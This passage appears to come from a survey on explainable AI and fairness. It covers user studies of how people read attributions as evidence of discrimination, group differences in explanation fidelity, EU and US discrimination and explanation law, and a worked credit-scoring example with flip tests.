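These measures can also make a successful correction look like a failure. For smiling people with neckties, the original network's heatmaps showed strong negative relevance in the rectangle, meaning that the necktie counted against a smile. Suppose debiasing changes a pixel's relevance from −2 to 0. The necktie no longer matters there, but if the heatmap keeps its signs, the formula for the fall in relevance gives −2 − 0 = −2, which looks like an increase in reliance. *From Hope to Safety* (2023), which introduced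 RR-ClArC, avoids this by dividing the absolute relevance on the artifact by the absolute relevance in the whole image. In its experiments, a method that directly penalises input gradients often left the smallest share of relevance on the artifact, but RR-ClArC usually had the best trade-off between accuracy on images with the artifact and accuracy on clean ones.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026), a later account by one of the researchers, reports that they also used concept relevance propagation to find the neurons most closely related to the necktie. This would help with an attribute such as gender, which a rectangle cannot cover because it has no fixed place in the picture. The equalized odds difference in these experiments compares people with and without neckties, not men and women. A network that no longer relies on neckties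 could still recognise smiles less accurately in men, and checking this would require error rates for each gender.

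## Using attributions as evidence of discrimination

The researchers who studied neckties could compare their heatmaps with error rates. A loan officer, a rejected applicant or a judge may see only an explanation, and has to work out what it implies about the decision. Several experiments have tested how well people do this.

### Gendered words and overruled recommendations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Every biography came with an AI recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

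The highlights came from two real logistic regression models, one restricted to job-related words and the other to gendered words. Schoeffer and colleagues chose biographies on which both models agreed, so all three groups got identical recommendations. They generated the highlights with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one input. The study therefore tests how people read attributions, whatever method produced them, and not the quality of any layer-wise method.

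The recommendations were correct for 8 of the 14 people. All six mistakes followed a stereotype. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

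The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words considered the AI less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. Participants who gave the lowest fairness rating overruled 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But the suspicious participants were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Knowing that a model uses gendered words does not show which of its predictions are wrong.

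The gap between women and men nevertheless fell by half when the highlighted words were gendered. Schoeffer and colleagues explain that participants labeled more women as professors, whether or not they were. The gap is also very sensitive to overruling of any kind, because every mistaken recommendation in the chosen biographies follows the stereotype. If participants had overruled recommendations at random, the gap would have been 22.5 points at an overruling rate of 35% and 15 points at 40%. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from general distrust of the AI.

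The job-related highlights are more troubling for anyone who relies on explanations to prevent discrimination. They made the AI look fairer but widened the gaps between women and men, even though the AI's recommendations were the same.

### Gender, and a women's college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a similar experiment on loans with 350 participants and added a proxy for gender. They took real loan records, gave each borrower an invented gender, and made late repayment more common among the women. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw the borrower's university instead, which could be a women's college. Each participant judged two sets of ten borrowers, and in each set the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

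The explanation was a bar chart of each feature's weight times its value, which for a linear model like theirs is the same calculation as the basic relevance rule. Participants who saw a chart that included gender were more likely to notice that the model was unfair, but seeing a chart that included the university made no significant difference.

In both versions, however, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who saw only the prediction, but about as many men. They did so even when they could see the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people rationalise a prediction instead of questioning it. The chart also made decisions more accurate, but this benefit is doubtful. The researchers had built the link between women and late repayment into the data, so refusing more women could increase accuracy.

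After the first ten borrowers, participants learned that the model had approved women at too low a rate. Some who had seen universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. Without the charts, this second disclosure made people more aware of the unfairness but did not significantly change the balance of their decisions. With the charts, disclosure improved both awareness and decisions in the university version. An attribution to a proxy therefore seems to be useful only if the reader also knows what the feature is a proxy for and that the model's outcomes are unequal.

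### Explaining the bias itself

Another approach is to show decision-makers the group disparity directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the model's ethnic bias, in varying orders. The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts so that they could balance them across groups. Accuracy stayed at about 60%, while the differences in how each participant treated the groups shrank.

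The design can produce this result even if participants are unbiased. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gap between groups and ignored its direction, so averaging over participants doesn't cancel out random errors. With 8 decisions, a participant's false positive rate for each sex is calculated from only two prisoners. The last column below shows the average gap expected from an unbiased participant who wrongly denies parole 40% of the time.

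| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by race (points) | Expected without any bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 29.2 | 39.6 | 36 |
| With AI | 16 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 27 |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 19 |

Chance alone would produce a decline of about the same size. Daish and colleagues report finding no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation before the study, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the unequal numbers explain the decline.

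A long report can also reassure people for no good reason. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the output of a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone passes. Some participants also saw true additional information, including the model's accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. They agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who saw less.

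Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 raised a concern about race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed the rule, so the experiment isn't evidence against attributions. But it does suggest that an auditor should not surround a revealing attribution with accurate but irrelevant figures.

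Most of these participants were members of the public. In a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one.

### What the literature promises

Published claims about explanations are often more confident than these results warrant. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven typical claims. Some articles say that explanations make AI fairer, without specifying how. Others say that explanations help people report unfairness, find its source, reduce it or judge it for themselves. The remaining two claims are that explanations make people feel fairly treated and that they let people apply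 their own ideas of fairness.

Deck and colleagues object that many authors never say which kind of fairness they mean or why using a sensitive feature would be wrong in the case they discuss. They also question whether making people feel fairly treated is a sensible goal. In one study they cite, people's opinion of a system's fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was good for them. A better goal would be for people to judge correctly whether a system is fair.

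Whoever supplies an explanation often has something to hide. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by John-Mathews which found that providers have an incentive to choose the type of explanation least likely to provoke complaints. A rejected applicant usually receives a single explanation from a remote system, and Deck and colleagues also cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone in this position cannot detect whether the explanation is a lie.

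### When explanations are worse for one group

Even an explanation that nobody has manipulated may describe the model less accurately for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied this problem in surrogate explanations, where people read a simple model that imitates a complicated one. They measured fidelity, the degree to which the two models agree, for four explanation methods and two kinds of model, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice.

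Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups. On a second measure, fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 21% below the average. Giving the groups equal weight while training the surrogate reduced these differences in some cases but did not eliminate them.

A surrogate whose fidelity differs between groups can hide a disparity. Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while its surrogate approves 68% of men and 60% of women. An auditor who relies on the surrogate finds a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here the errors are −2 points for men and +10 for women, a difference of 12 points.

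These figures do not apply to layer-wise methods, which use the network's own weights and activations instead of fitting a surrogate model. Layer-wise methods can treat groups unequally in another way. For example, the basic relevance rule assigns no relevance to sex for whichever group the data file codes as 0. An auditor could detect this by comparing attributions with flip tests in each group.

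Popoola and Sheppard (2026) treat differences between explanations as a form of unfairness in their own right in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group and both get a loan, but the explanations show that the model penalised one of them more for debt. They propose that people with the same relevant features should get the same distribution of explanations in every group.

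This is a useful warning sign but too strict as a rule, because the employer who adds 10 points to women's test results to correct a faulty test would violate it. Popoola and Sheppard also ask whether all groups can understand and act on explanations equally well, and they say no existing metric measures this.

### What European law asks

EU directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination by sex and by ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, including loans. The directive on age covers employment, so a case about age discrimination in lending depends mostly on national law. In a case of direct sex discrimination, a court asks whether the lender treated the applicant less favourably than it treated, or would have treated, someone of the other sex in a comparable situation, and a flip test constructs such a person.

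A decision can pass the flip test and still be direct discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held since 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. If a model used pregnancy in its decisions, changing only the recorded sex would not reveal this.

To claim indirect discrimination, an applicant must first show that the lender's rule disadvantages the group. The lender can then defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the lender. A failed flip test or a large gap in approvals could plausibly be such a fact, but few applicants can obtain either without the lender's cooperation.

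Data protection law gives people a separate right to information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

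The Court suggested that a company might satisfy this duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Such an explanation is closer to a flip test on ordinary features than to an attribution. The ruling is about understanding a decision, so an explanation can meet the standard without revealing whether the decision was discriminatory.

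The data protection right covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that affects them using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not prescribe an explanation method. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this right and most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so applicants need to check which dates governed the decision.

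### What American law asks

Disparate treatment is the American counterpart of direct discrimination. American credit rules forbid scoring systems from using sex or race. They allow a statistically sound system to use age, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The exception therefore depends on the sign of age's effect, and flip tests at several ages would be better evidence of that than a single attribution.

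Courts may also need to know whether the attribute changed the outcome or only contributed to it. In employment cases about sex or race, it can be enough that the attribute was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In age cases, the Supreme Court requires that the decision would have been different without it. An attribution resembles evidence that the attribute contributed to the decision, and a flip test resembles evidence that it changed the outcome, although neither shows what a human decision-maker was thinking.

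In a disparate impact case, the claimant identifies a practice that causes a disparity, the defendant tries to justify it, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Sharma reports that lenders look for such disparities with the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign, taken from federal hiring guidelines. Lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to the ratio.

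The legal status of disparate impact claims in lending has become uncertain. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015, but under a different statute, the Fair Housing Act. Whether a gap in approval rates can support a claim therefore depends on the type of loan, the state and the rules in force at the time.

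A lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them how to ask for the reasons. It cannot just state that the applicant's score was too low. Attributions fit most naturally into American law here, because the official commentary on the rules describes two ways to select the reasons from a credit score, and both compare the applicant with a reference value. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants.

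### One refused loan

Consider a lender that computes

score = 0.6 × income − 0.2 × break − 0.05 × woman

and approves scores of at least 0.25, where "break" is 1 for anyone who has taken a career break. A woman with an income of 0.7 and a career break scores 0.17, so the lender refuses her. Different kinds of evidence answer different legal questions about this refusal.

| Legal question | Evidence |
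|---|---|
| Which factors led to the refusal? | Attributions, with the reference stated |
| Would a man with the same file have got the loan? | Flip test |
| Does the lender's practice disadvantage women? | Approval rates for women and men |
| Is the practice justified, and was there a fairer alternative? | Repayment records, business aims and tests of other models |
| Why did the lender use these factors? | Documents and testimony |

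We can apply the two American methods of choosing reasons directly to this formula. Suppose applicants who only just passed have an average income of 0.5, 10% of them have taken a break and 40% are women. Among all applicants, the average income is 0.8, 30% have taken a break and 50% are women.

| Factor | Her points | Compared with those who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
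| Income | 0.42 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Career break | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Sex | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.025 |

The career break is the main reason in both comparisons. Income counts against her in the second but in her favour in the first, so the lender's choice of reference determines whether she learns that her income was too low. It also affects whether she learns about the role of her sex. A lender that reports the two largest reasons would include sex in the first comparison, where only the career break counts more heavily against her, but not in the second. If the lender used a neural network instead of this formula, the choice of attribution method could also change the reported reasons.

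In a flip test, which changes only the recorded sex, her score would be 0.22 and the lender would still refuse the loan. Sex lowered her score but did not decide the outcome. It does decide the outcome for a woman with a career break and an income of 0.8. She scores 0.23 and is refused, while a man with the same file scores 0.28 and gets the loan. Testing only the first applicant's decision would miss this. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, the difference of 0.05 could itself be less favourable treatment.

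The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested can also fail to reveal discrimination. The lender could truthfully tell the first applicant that she would have got the loan without the career break, or with an income of about 0.83. A man with a career break needs an income of only 0.75. Even if both applicants received accurate explanations, neither would learn that the lender holds women to a higher standard unless they compared those explanations.

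Suppose the lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women. The adverse impact ratio is 0.75, below the traditional threshold of 0.8. This is evidence that women are disadvantaged, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the career-break rule, the sex term or differences in income. To find out, an auditor could remove each term in turn, rerun the model on the same applicants and count the approvals again.

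*Purpose and justification.* The sex term would be unlawful under American credit rules whatever the approval rates, and anyone who can read the formula can see it. A neural network has no single weight for sex that an investigator could look up, so they would have to run flip tests on many applicants instead. The career-break rule is harder to judge. Suppose the lender's records show that 6% of borrowers with a career break default, compared with 5% of the others. The rule would then have some basis, and a court would have to decide whether such a small difference justifies the disadvantage to women.

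The answer may depend on the alternative models. Suppose that a model using time in the current job instead of career breaks, and without the sex term, predicts defaults equally well and approves 80% of men and 72% of women. The ratio would rise to 0.90, and the lender would struggle to argue that it needs the career-break rule. If the model predicted defaults less well, the lender could object that the alternative doesn't meet its business objective, an argument that Sharma notes some writers accept. Someone has to build and test the alternative to find out, because the first applicant's attributions and flip test would be the same either way.
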